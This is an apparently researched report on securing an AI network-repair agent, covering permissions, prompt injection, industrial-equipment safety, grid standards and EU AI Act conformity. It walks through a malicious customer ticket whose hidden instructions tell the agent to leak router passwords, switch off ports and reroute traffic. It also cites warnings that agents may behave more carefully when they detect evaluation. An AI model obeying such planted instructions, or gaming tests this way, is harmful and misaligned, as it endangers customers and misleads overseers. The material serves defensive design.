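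The usual remedy is delegation, in which the agent handles each request with the rights of whoever made it. This stops a trainee from using the agent to change a router, but it doesn't work for customer tickets. Customers have no right to change routes, so an agent limited to the rights of everyone whose text it had read could not repair anything. The operator has to treat tickets only as information and base the agent's permissions solely on the alarm and the agent's own role.

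Many companies put a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy adds the credential to each request, so the model never receives it and cannot leak it. Thakker warns that if the proxy does this for any request, it is itself a confused deputy. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, they also look identical in the logs. He therefore wants proxies to have a separate identity for each agent, narrow rights and a list of permitted destinations. NIST similarly holds that stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of delegation, least privilege, access decisions that always follow fixed rules, and separation of the policy from the agent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

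### A permission table and a malicious ticket

The regional operator could replace its single account with the permissions below. A proxy holds the credentials, and the policy service checks every request.

| Tool and action | Scope | Credential lasts | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm feed, read | All alarms | 1 hour, renewable | None |
| Ticket system, read and add notes | Tickets from customers behind the routers in the job | 30 minutes | None |
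| Network map, read | Whole map | 1 hour, renewable | None |
| Router settings, read | All routers, with passwords removed | 1 hour, renewable | None |
| Route preference, change | The two edge routers in the job, if the second link has 40 percent spare capacity | One command, at most 5 minutes | None within these limits, otherwise duty engineer |
| Ports, switch on or off | The two edge routers in the job | One command, at most 5 minutes | Duty engineer |
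| Core routers, any change | The router in the request | One command, at most 5 minutes | Duty engineer |
| Customer login service, restart | One server at a time | One command, at most 5 minutes | None |
| DNS and cloud control software, restart | One server at a time | One command, at most 5 minutes | Duty engineer |
| Staff chat, post | Duty engineer only | 1 hour, renewable | None |
| Notes on past repairs, add | Routers in the job | 30 minutes | An engineer reviews each note before later jobs can read it |

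The last row covers the agent's memory, which was not on the original list of six tools, so an operator that starts from that list can easily overlook it.

Suppose a customer reports a slow connection and adds four instructions for any automated system that reads the ticket: email him the router passwords, switch off the port that serves the pumping station, restart the DNS servers and move the district's traffic to the backup link. That evening, the district's edge router raises a genuine alarm. The customer connects through that router, so his ticket is within the job's scope, and the model treats all four instructions as guidance.

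The email fails because the agent has no tool for sending one, and the router tool has removed the passwords anyway. The policy service rejects the port command because the router is in another district. The DNS restart goes to the duty engineer, who can see that there is no DNS alarm. The route change passes because the alarm is active, the router is part of the job, and the second link has 55 percent spare capacity. If the main link had only a brief disturbance, 4,000 households and a clinic now have slower service for no good reason.

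The attacker's successful instruction uses a command that the agent needs on most nights, so banning the command would stop the attack but also most of the repairs. With the capacity limit in place, the attacker can slow the district down but cannot overload the link. He can also file more tickets so that the agent keeps sending the engineer approval requests, and the table does not limit their number.

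### Keeping tickets away from the router tool

A filter could search tickets for hidden instructions before the agent reads them. The agencies recommend this only as a partial measure, and NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update. One reason is that attackers can keep filing tickets for free. If a filter stops 99 percent of hidden instructions and an attacker sends 200 versions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87 percent, assuming the attempts are independent.

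Some harmful text also contains no instruction. A customer may falsely write that an engineer fixed the same fault last month by moving the district to the backup link. An honest customer could write the same sentence, and the filter has no record of last month's repair to check it against. A stricter filter would discard useful reports. If it wrongly blocked one genuine ticket in 50, an operator that receives 500 genuine tickets a day would lose ten of them.

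Other designs limit what hidden instructions can do if they get past a filter. The agencies suggest separate roles for a "Reader" and an "Actuator". In the repair system, a reading model without tools would receive the ticket and fill in a form with the area, the start time and one of eight fault types. A conventional program would reject any other content. A second model, which can use the router tool, would receive only the form. A hidden instruction could make the first model choose "no mobile service" instead of "slow broadband", but the model could not pass on a command because the form has no field for one. Adding a free-text field for remarks would remove this protection.

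In another design, the model plans every step from the alarm and the device readings before the agent opens any ticket. A ticket can then supply a detail, such as which street to test first, but cannot add a step. But the agent also cannot change its plan when a ticket reveals something important, and adapting to new information is much of the reason for using an agent.

A system can also label data by origin. The policy service then refuses a router command if the router's name or the new route came from a ticket. Booth and colleagues list tracking prompts and input sources among the areas that NIST may explore. Labels are hard to maintain inside a language model because everything it writes after reading a ticket may depend on that ticket. The system would have to label all later output as untrusted, which would block nearly every repair. Labels therefore work best together with a separate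 model that reads the tickets.

With these designs, the agent completes fewer repairs. Suppose that, of 100 faults, the agent can solve 75 from alarms and error counters and another 15 with the help of the form. The other ten depend on a customer's own words, such as a report that a lorry hit the green cabinet beside the school. The agent can then solve at most 90, and the engineer gets the rest. At 20 faults a night, that means two more calls to the engineer, and the operator can decide whether keeping strangers' text away from its routers is worth the extra calls. Log entries need the same treatment as tickets.

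An operator comparing designs should measure both the share of faults repaired when there is no attack and the share of attacks that lead to an unwanted command. The second measure needs caution, because the agencies warn that tests of agent security can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. A filter's score therefore depends heavily on which attacks the testers thought of. An engineer can check the form's main protection without a score, by reading the program and confirming that it accepts only eight fault types.

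### NIST's project on agent identity

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The project would apply existing identity standards to agents within companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for a later phase. The possible uses are office work, security analysis, and software development and deployment. Network repair is not among them, although software deployment raises similar questions about who may apply a change.

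The paper considers these protocols and standards, among others.

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Gives models a consistent way to find and use tools | Connect the agent to its tools |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens that carry specific rights | Grant router access for 30 minutes |
| OpenID Connect | Passes on proof of a user's identity | Add the engineer's identity to her request |
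| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running software cryptographic identities | Replace the static key |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Withdraw a retired agent's access everywhere |
| Next Generation Access Control | Bases access rules on attributes of users and resources | Tie access to the alarm and the router's customers |

NIST's August post adds newer specifications. Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession ties a token to its rightful holder's key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. Rich Authorization Requests let a token specify an action in detail, such as one route change on one router. The one-command credentials in the permission table would need something similar.

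The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme note for a talk by Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that at another conference he put the number at around 650, most with dozens of pages of attachments. More respondents wanted to develop existing standards further than to replace them. NIST also decided to include agents that act for consumers. That does not affect the repair agent directly, but it could matter once customers' own agents start filing tickets.

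*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October and written with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own accountable identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

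The next steps are demonstrations and then a practice guide with example designs and lessons from the laboratory. The NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis through its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, which also has a summary of the responses to the paper. David Soto, security chief at the firm Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". That is fair of the finished guidance, but operators can already use most of the protocols in the table. They can also consult the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), industry guidance that leaves out model training and content safety.

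### Permitted but unwise

In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security firm Sequretek, points out that an employee with permission to do something may still recognise that it falls outside her responsibilities. A company cannot assume that an agent will make the same distinction. The agent's request reaches the receiving system with a valid identity and the necessary permission, whether or not it makes sense.

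Suppose the main link to a town starts losing a little data at two in the morning. The agent asks to move the traffic to the second link, and the request passes every check in the permission table. But a contractor will cut the second link at three to replace a duct, and the notice is in an email to the planning department. An engineer who knew about the work would leave the traffic on the damaged link, which still carries calls, and call the contractor.

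The operator could prevent this mistake by giving the policy service access to a calendar of planned works. The next mistake might involve a hospital copying its records to a backup site that night, or a festival that has tripled the number of phones in a village. Each new rule requires someone to foresee the problem and supply data that a program can read.

More rules also block more sound repairs. If the policy service applied ten such rules and each wrongly refused 2 percent of sound repairs, independently of the others, it would refuse about 18 percent of them. Customers affected by those faults would wait for the duty engineer, as they did before the operator bought the agent.

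## What changes when the agent can reach industrial equipment?

Suppose the regional operator gives its repair agent a seventh tool, which starts and stops the cooling machines in one of its data centres, because cooling alarms also go off at night and restarting a machine clears many of them. The agent can now control operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses a definition of OT that includes building management and fire control systems, so every large data centre has OT.

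An agent that can reach industrial equipment can cause physical harm that remains after someone reverses its command. A bad cooling command can destroy servers or injure a technician, while a bad route change leaves people with slow service or none until someone reverses it.

### Why a restart can be dangerous

An office that suspects a break-in will often disconnect the affected computer, because losing an hour's work is better than losing confidential files. Plant engineers usually put physical safety and availability first, because the industrial process continues when the computer stops.

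In a data centre, that process is heating. A hall whose servers give off 1 megawatt might hold 2,000 cubic metres of air, weighing about 2.4 tonnes. If the cooling stopped and only the air absorbed the heat, the air would warm by 15 degrees in under 40 seconds. The floor and metal racks also absorb heat, so the same rise takes some minutes, and many data centres gain more time with a tank of cold water. A 20,000-litre tank that can warm by 10 degrees absorbs 1 megawatt for about 14 minutes.

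A chiller, the machine that cools the water, may need six minutes to reach full output after a restart, while an office computer is usually back in a minute or two. Restarting only the chiller's controller, the small computer that runs it, can also be risky. Depending on the installer's settings, pumps may stop during the restart, or a fan may start while a technician is working on it. Maintenance staff therefore padlock a machine's power switch in the off position before working on it.

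A data centre's power supply can affect other users of the grid. When the grid's voltage dips, a data centre can switch to its batteries, and if many do so at once, the grid loses a large load within seconds. According to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026), the head of NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, pointed to events in Virginia and Texas where data centres had amplified instability. The federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for such loads by the end of 2026. The drafts would apply to loads of 50 megawatts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). A regional data centre is probably too small to be covered, but an agent that manages the power supply of many small ones could switch them all to batteries at once.

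### Advice on language models in plants

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published their principles for AI in operational technology (OT). They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", where "safety" means physical safety. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The principles are voluntary and cover AI agents.

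An agent that judges whether a smoke alarm is false is clearly making a safety decision. It is less obvious whether the cooling tool involves such decisions. Stopping a chiller to clear a fault looks like maintenance, but if the other chiller has failed, the same command overheats the hall. The operator should therefore treat any command that could cause physical harm in some state of the plant as a safety decision, unless something outside the agent prevents the harm.

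The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's ability to actively control equipment without a person involved, and to make sure every process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They say language models typically work in business networks, on data exported from the plant. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and nothing outside has a permanent connection into it. The seventh tool, however, needs a connection into the plant. An agent that read exported temperatures and suggested a restart to the duty engineer would fit the advice much better.

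Reverting to manual control works only if someone can still do it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, so the operator should have its engineers run the cooling by hand regularly. They also warn that AI may be too slow for some equipment. A hosted model that takes 20 seconds per step is fast enough for a tank that lasts 14 minutes, but too slow for batteries that have to take over from the grid within thousandths of a second.

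Before any of this, the agencies want companies to consider whether an established technology would meet the need. Ordinary cooling controllers can already switch to a spare chiller when one fails, so the operator would have to show which night-time faults those controllers miss and the agent would fix.

### Security levels based on the attacker

The nine agencies note that current AI standards mainly suit IT, not OT. The IEC 62443 series, the main set of security standards for industrial control systems, is designed for OT, but its core parts predate today's agents.

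IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between them. In the data centre, the chillers and their controllers could form one zone, the batteries and switchgear another, and the fire system a third. The agent would belong to the business network, and one narrow conduit would carry its start and stop commands to the cooling zone.

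The series has seven foundational requirements. The last column shows what happens to each when the agent stops the only working chiller by mistake.

| Foundational requirement | What it demands | When the agent stops the wrong chiller |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Users, programs and devices prove who or what they are | The agent's identity is genuine |
| Use control | Each identity can do only what the company allows | The company allows this command |
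| System integrity | Nobody tampers with software or messages, and inputs are valid | The command is valid and arrives unaltered |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read sensitive data | No data leaks |
| Restricted data flow | Traffic between zones uses approved conduits | The command uses the approved conduit |
| Timely response to events | The system records security violations and staff respond | The log shows a normal command |
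| Resource availability | Essential functions survive overload, and staff can restore the system | A backup restores the controller's settings, but the hall may already be too hot |

A company sets a target security level for each zone according to the attacker it expects. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers those with the same means and knowledge but extensive resources and high motivation.

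An authorised agent's mistake is accidental, which suggests level 1. But at that level, IEC 62443-3-3, the part of the series that lists requirements for whole systems, requires a system to identify and restrict its human users, and it extends these requirements to programs only from level 2. The requirement most likely to stop the mistaken command is dual approval, under which two people must agree to an action that could seriously affect the process. It appears only at level 4, which is meant for defence against the strongest attackers. A company can adopt dual approval without the rest of level 4, but the levels alone would not lead it to do so.

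Another part of the series, IEC 62443-3-2, partly makes up for this. It requires companies to assess the possible consequences in each zone, and to separate safety equipment from the rest or treat the whole zone as safety-related. An operator can include the agent's mistakes in that assessment, but must still decide how strong the protection should be, because the scale measures attackers and an agent's mistake involves no attacker.

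US agencies recently defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The definition covers an agent that breaks out of its limits by itself, but not the chiller case, because the operator gave the agent the task and the command was within its limits. An operator that prepares only for attacks and control incidents will have no plan for this kind of mistake.

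### What can vetting mean for software?

The North American power grid has mandatory security standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), which NERC writes and FERC approves. They do not bind the regional operator, which is in Europe, but they specify in detail who may have access to industrial systems and how companies must handle changes.

CIP-004 covers people with access to the more important systems. Before they get access, the company must confirm their identity, check seven years of criminal history and train them. It must repeat the training at least every 15 months, authorise access according to need, review the authorisations every quarter and remove access within 24 hours when someone is dismissed.

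The rules on access are easy to apply to an agent, since a company can authorise, review and revoke its service account. Background checks are harder to apply, because they look for signs that a person might abuse access, such as a criminal record, which an agent doesn't have. The nearest equivalent is a record of how the agent behaved in tests on a copy of the plant. This record goes out of date faster than a person's, because it covers only the model version the operator tested.

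Engineers at the AI laboratory also need vetting, because they can change how the agent treats a chiller. They can do this without an account at the data centre, so a rule about people with access to the plant's systems would not cover them. The operator could ask the laboratory, through the software firm, how many people can change the model and who reviews their changes.

CIP-010 requires a company to keep a baseline of each system's configuration, authorise any change to it, and check beforehand which security controls the change could affect. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, installed software, any custom software, open network ports and security patches. A new model on the laboratory's servers changes none of these. *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy for power companies, therefore proposes a list of other changes, not included in the standard,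 that should reopen an approval, such as a new model version, wider permissions, newly connected data or the removal of a human approval step.

According to a post on the trade forum Energy Central, the CIP standards neither permit nor forbid AI, because nearly all of them predate generative AI. FERC's staff addressed AI in an October 2026 report on that year's audits. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks under the CIP standards. Companies generally had the tools under control but handled their access differently. The staff linked the tools to the parts of CIP-004 on granting and revoking access and on protecting system information, not to those on training and background checks. FERC's examples were ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which are mostly office assistants. The report created no new standard, and such reports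 do not bind the Commission, as FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) states of itself.

Another finding in the 2026 report could matter more for agents, although FERC did not connect it with AI. In two cases, a single control centre ran power plants for several companies, each of which rated its own systems as low impact. Together, those systems met the criteria for medium impact, which brings stricter rules. The same could happen if one supplier's agent controlled 15 wind farms of 120 megawatts each. Each farm would be far below the 1,500-megawatt threshold for a medium-impact generation control centre, but the agent would control 1,800 megawatts in total.

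NERC's vice president of engineering and standards, Soo Jin Kim, said that the operating environment was changing faster than standards development, according to the American Public Power Association. The standards update for virtualisation, which lets one physical computer run several separate systems, is one example. FERC approved it in March 2026 under a case number from 2024, as T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports.

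NERC's review of the CIP standards, published in January 2026, includes AI among the emerging risks, according to Buchanan's slides, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (2026). NERC is also a founding member of an industry project to assess AI in grid operations. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes the planned framework, which will cover failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails. FERC's first compliance guidance on AI, from November 2026, deals with energy trading, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). Under the guidance, a company remains responsible for manipulative trades that its AI directed, but the guidance does not cover the control of equipment.

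### One cooling command, analysed step by step

Neither set of standards covers an authorised command that is wrong, so the operator needs a method from safety engineering. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because risks in agentic systems often come from interactions between parts, not from a flaw in one part. They do not explain how to use STPA, which examines how each command could cause harm even when every component works as designed.

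For example, the 1-megawatt hall has a 20,000-litre tank and two chillers, either of which can cool the hall alone. The command is "stop chiller 2".

The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as injury, ruined equipment or an outage for customers. They then name the hazards, the states of the plant that could lead to those losses. The two hazards here are that the hall goes without cooling for longer than the tank lasts, and that a chiller runs when it could hurt someone or damage itself.

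Next they draw the control structure. The duty engineer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the cooling controller, and the controller runs the chillers. Readings travel back the same way, so the agent gets all its information about the plant from the controller. If chiller 1's status is "on" while its pump has failed, the agent will be wrong about the plant even though nobody has tampered with anything.

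The analyst using STPA then checks whether it is unsafe to give the command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to keep it in force too long.

| "Stop chiller 2" | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Chiller 1 reports "on" but delivers no cooling | The tank warms up and the hall overheats |
| Not given | Chiller 2 is leaking refrigerant, and the agent keeps it running to avoid downtime | The leak harms a technician or ruins the chiller |
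| Mistimed | The agent starts chiller 1 and stops chiller 2 at once, without waiting six minutes for full output | The tank may use up almost half its reserve |
| Held too long | The agent stops chiller 2 and then cannot restart it | The hall has no spare if chiller 1 fails later |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. A security measure can cause the last case. Credentials that expire after one command suit a route change, but a restart takes two commands, and if the policy service refuses the second, the chiller stays off. The directorate's advice that an agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain can also leave the chiller off if the agent stops halfway through a restart. The security version of the method, STPA-Sec, adds causes that an attacker could create, such as a false "on" signal from chiller 1.

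The tank lasts 14 minutes and a chiller needs six to reach full output, so a chiller must start within eight minutes. The analysts can halve that to four to allow for inaccurate readings and a tank that is already warm. Under the resulting limit, the cooling controller starts an available chiller if the meters show no cooling for four minutes, whatever the agent has ordered.

This limit deals with a wrong stop and a stop held too long. It does not shorten the gap after a mistimed stop, but a full tank covers the six minutes that chiller 1 needs. The limit does not help when the agent fails to stop a dangerous chiller. That case needs an independent safety system with its own sensors, logic and means of shutting the machine down. A simple example is a pressure switch wired directly to the compressor, which cuts the power regardless of software commands. A leak would need a gas detector wired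 the same way.

The analysis must also cover the new limit, because a chiller that starts by itself can injure the technician repairing it. The padlocked switch must physically cut the power so that the controller cannot start a locked machine. If neither chiller can run, staff must shut down servers in an order agreed beforehand with customers such as the hospital.

The limit protects the hall only if a single fault cannot make both the agent and the controller fail. Suppose the agent orders a harmful stop on one night in 500, and the controller fails to respond one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the hall loses its cooling on about one night in 50,000. Now suppose both rely on the same flow meter, which falsely shows cooling on one night in 2,000. If the agent then stops the working chiller, the controller will not react, and the hall loses its cooling about 25 times as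 often. The controller therefore needs its own meter, and staff should be able to change the four-minute setting only at the controller's cabinet, where the agent has no access.

The setting also depends on how much power the servers draw. Above about 1.4 megawatts, the tank lasts less than ten minutes, which is too short for a four-minute wait and a six-minute startup. The operator has to recalculate the limit whenever customers add equipment, so this step belongs in the hall's change procedure.

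STPA does not show how often any of these cases will happen, and it can miss a plant state that none of the analysts thought of. It also takes more time as the number of commands grows. Start and stop need eight table rows, but the 40 commands in a full building management system would need 160, many with several examples. That would be a good reason for the operator to give the agent only start and stop.

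## How can anyone show that an agent conforms?

The regional operator may have narrowed its agent's permissions and analysed every cooling command, but the hospital that rents its lines cannot see that. Product law has an established way to give outsiders evidence. For a router's power supply, for example, a standard sets fixed requirements, such as how hot the casing may get. The manufacturer tests a few units, and the results apply to the rest because the factory makes them all to the same design. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, or an outside assessor issues a certificate. If a design change affects safety, the manufacturer tests again.

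### What an agent does to this routine

The routine depends on a product that stays the same between two tests, and the repair agent does not stay the same.

Unlike a power supply, an agent can respond to the same alarm with a different repair each time. Passing a test once therefore shows that the agent can make a good repair, but not how often it does. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota et al., 2025), a survey of trust and security in multi-agent systems, identifies this lack of repeatability as an obstacle to verification and compliance audits. Testers can address it by running each fault many times and reporting how often the agent makes a good repair.

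After a model update, the product in use differs from the one that was tested. If the software firm tests the agent in March and the AI laboratory replaces the model in June, the firm's declaration describes a system that no longer runs. A power supply manufacturer would know about a new component because it orders the parts itself, but the laboratory can change the model without any action by the firm or the operator.

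An agent's memory can gradually change its behavior even if no single addition to that memory would prompt a new test. For example, an agent may add a few lines to its notes after each repair. After a year, those notes may lead it to use backup links far more often than it did in the tests.

New tools cause the least trouble because somebody has to decide to add them. The cooling tool was added on a known date and somebody was responsible for it, as with a new part in the power supply.

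### Self-assessment under the AI Act

If the repair agent is high-risk, it falls under point 2 of the AI Act's Annex III. For such systems the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the provider, here the software firm, assesses its own system without an outside body. The firm checks that its quality management meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows how the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and that its development work and monitoring after the sale match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

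Outside scrutiny comes later, if at all. Nannini and colleagues point out that market surveillance authorities can demand documentation and source code. Makers of power supplies also assess their own products, but an authority can buy a power supply and repeat the test. To repeat a test of the repair agent, it would need a copy of the network, the same model version and the agent's notes from the day of the test. Source code would help little, because the agent's choices come mostly from a model on the laboratory's servers.

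The firm can now rely on a harmonised standard for one of these checks. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, on quality management. It is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17. The presumption covers how the firm organises its work, but not the agent's accuracy or resistance to attack.

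### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The relevant draft standard for resistance to attack is *prEN 18282*, from CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write the AI Act's standards. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took comments until 15 July.

When a delayed draft skips the final vote, CEN and CENELEC (2025) leave the comments on it for the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, an expert's objection in June that the draft covers agents in too little detail may not change the first edition. Public access to the process is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November to make the process more transparent.

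The quality management standard took about nine months from the end of its comment stage to its citation. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be ready in spring 2027, well before the duties for high-risk systems begin that December. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that lawmakers set fixed dates that do not depend on the standards. If the standard is late, the software firm must still declare conformity by arguing directly from the Act's general wording.

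The draft covers poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each, it groups measures under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It defines indirect prompt injection, which includes the instruction a customer hides in a ticket. However, only about one of its more than fifty pages covers threats to generative models.

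The draft standard also defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties. When the repair agent switches off a port to clear an alarm, there is no attacker, so the firm could follow the whole standard without addressing that failure. The draft acknowledges that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and it lets a provider replace a measure it cannot implement with another if it justifies the change in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a young field, but it makes two declarations under the same standard hard to compare.

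A second way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement is to satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, which according to Nannini and colleagues is generally enough for a high-risk AI system. Products classed as "important", which may include the agent, follow the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedure, which can require an outside assessor. The software firm might therefore need an outsider to confirm that its agent resists hackers, while judging on its own whether the agent endangers emergency calls.

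Standards for this route are late too. The one for network management systems was due on 30 October, but the first standard did not appear until 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Nannini and colleagues write that the general standards planned under that Act do not deal with prompt injection.

### Can an agent that drifts comply?

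The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider can therefore plan, test and document some changes in advance, and these will not count as substantial modifications.

The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, has an older test for when a software update makes a product legally new. The update must change the product's functions or performance in a way the risk assessment did not anticipate, it must change the hazard or raise the risk, and someone must then supply the product or put it into service. Nannini and colleagues find that this test fits agents badly, because an agent can change gradually without an update or a new sale. The AI Act partly solves this, because Article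 43 requires a new assessment even when the modified system stays with its current user, but there must still be a modification that somebody can identify.

From this they argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift in their behaviour "cannot currently be placed on the EU market". The provider must show that the agent meets the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging, but its evidence covers only the behaviour it assessed. If the agent then finds unexpected uses for its tools, or its memory changes how it behaves, the evidence may no longer apply. A provider that cannot detect such drift cannot know whether the agent is still within the assessed range.

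The word "currently" is wrong, because the paper says elsewhere that the requirements bind systems placed on the market after the applicable dates. The date for these requirements was four months away when the paper was written, and it has since moved to December 2027. Until then, the AI Act's high-risk rules do not stop a firm from selling such an agent.

The rest of the argument is sound, though it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". A provider that cannot tell whether its agent has left the assessed range cannot prove that it is still inside. The practical question is how many agents are in that position. Nannini and colleagues list the minimum a provider needs: regular copies of the agent's tools, memory and policies, monitoring against the original results, automatic alerts when the difference grows too large, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial.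 The regional operator could copy the notes and policies every night. It could trace the model only if the laboratory identifies the version behind each answer and keeps old versions available for comparison.

Even good monitoring takes time to detect drift. Suppose the agent chooses a poor route in 1 percent of repairs and drift doubles this to 2 percent. The operator needs about 800 repairs, or 40 nights, to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. An engineer must also judge each repair, because the agent's own record of success might drift too.

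A provider can reduce the problem by assessing what the agent can do instead of what it usually does. If the assessment covers every command that the policy service allows, new behavior within those limits cannot produce an unassessed command. This works for harms that a limit can exclude, such as an overloaded link, but not for accuracy, since an agent can choose poor repairs while staying within every limit.

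A single agent with a few fixed tools, an unchanging model version and reviewed notes could therefore probably comply, but one that freely edits its own memory, finds new tools by itself and runs on a model that changes without notice probably could not. Conformity is even harder to show for groups of cooperating agents because, as Nannini and colleagues observe, nobody has published adequate methods for measuring drift among them.

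### How much testing would be enough?

Each step in a long repair must be very reliable. If each of 50 independent steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). For 99 percent of such jobs to succeed, each step must succeed about 99.98 percent of the time, or fail about once in 5,000 attempts.

The rule of thumb for failure-free trials comes from the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials. If the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent after about 3,000 trials. A firm that sees one failure needs about 4,700 trials in total to claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and a firm that sees two needs about 6,300.

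The trials also have to differ from one another. Running an agent 30 times on each of 100 old faults would show how much its answers vary, but the 3,000 runs would cover only 100 faults. If the agent handled all 100 well every time, the firm could claim only that the agent fails on fewer than about 3 percent of such faults.

On the live network, 3,000 changes take 150 nights at 20 a night. Ten simulated copies of the network, at ten minutes a fault, would finish 3,000 trials in about two days, so the number of trials alone doesn't justify skipping them. The difficulty is building a simulator whose faults resemble those that will occur next year.

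Drift undermines the result because each trial is evidence only about the agent as it was that day. If the laboratory replaces the model every 90 days, the agent makes 1,800 live changes on each version. Even if none of them failed, that record would support only a claim that fewer than 1 change in 600 fails. Simulated trials of a new model can start at once, but usually with an empty notes file, while the agent on the live network has a year of notes.

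Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that developers optimise agents for key tests, and that an agent may then adjust its behaviour to do well whenever it appears to be under evaluation. If the repair agent recognises 80 percent of the 3,000 simulated faults as tests and is more careful in those, only 600 trials show its ordinary behaviour. If none of those 600 fails, they support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 200. If the agent recognises every simulated fault as a test, the trials provide no evidence about ordinary nights.

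The operator can reduce this effect by letting the agent receive real alarms and propose commands that a program records but never sends. The agent then has few ways to tell the test from normal work. But this method mainly tests the agent's first response to an alarm, because the network doesn't react to unsent commands.

### What a certificate covers

Customers often ask for a certificate instead of this kind of evidence. Three certification schemes could come up in a contract for the repair agent.

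| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security within a scope it chooses | Whether the scope includes the agent, and whether anyone listed a misleading ticket as a risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Whether this particular agent is reliable enough for live routers |
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards around a company's AI agents, including tests of the agents | Whether the results hold for this operator's tools, notes and current model |

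The two ISO schemes certify how an organisation works. A software firm can hold both certificates and sell a bad agent, provided it identified the risks, decided what to do about them and kept records. The certificates are still useful, because a firm without such procedures probably would not notice that its agent had changed.

Nannini and colleagues warn against using ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute for the AI Act's quality management standard. They argue that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people outside it. This somewhat overstates the difference, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society. But their warning is legally sound. The Official Journal has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate under it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

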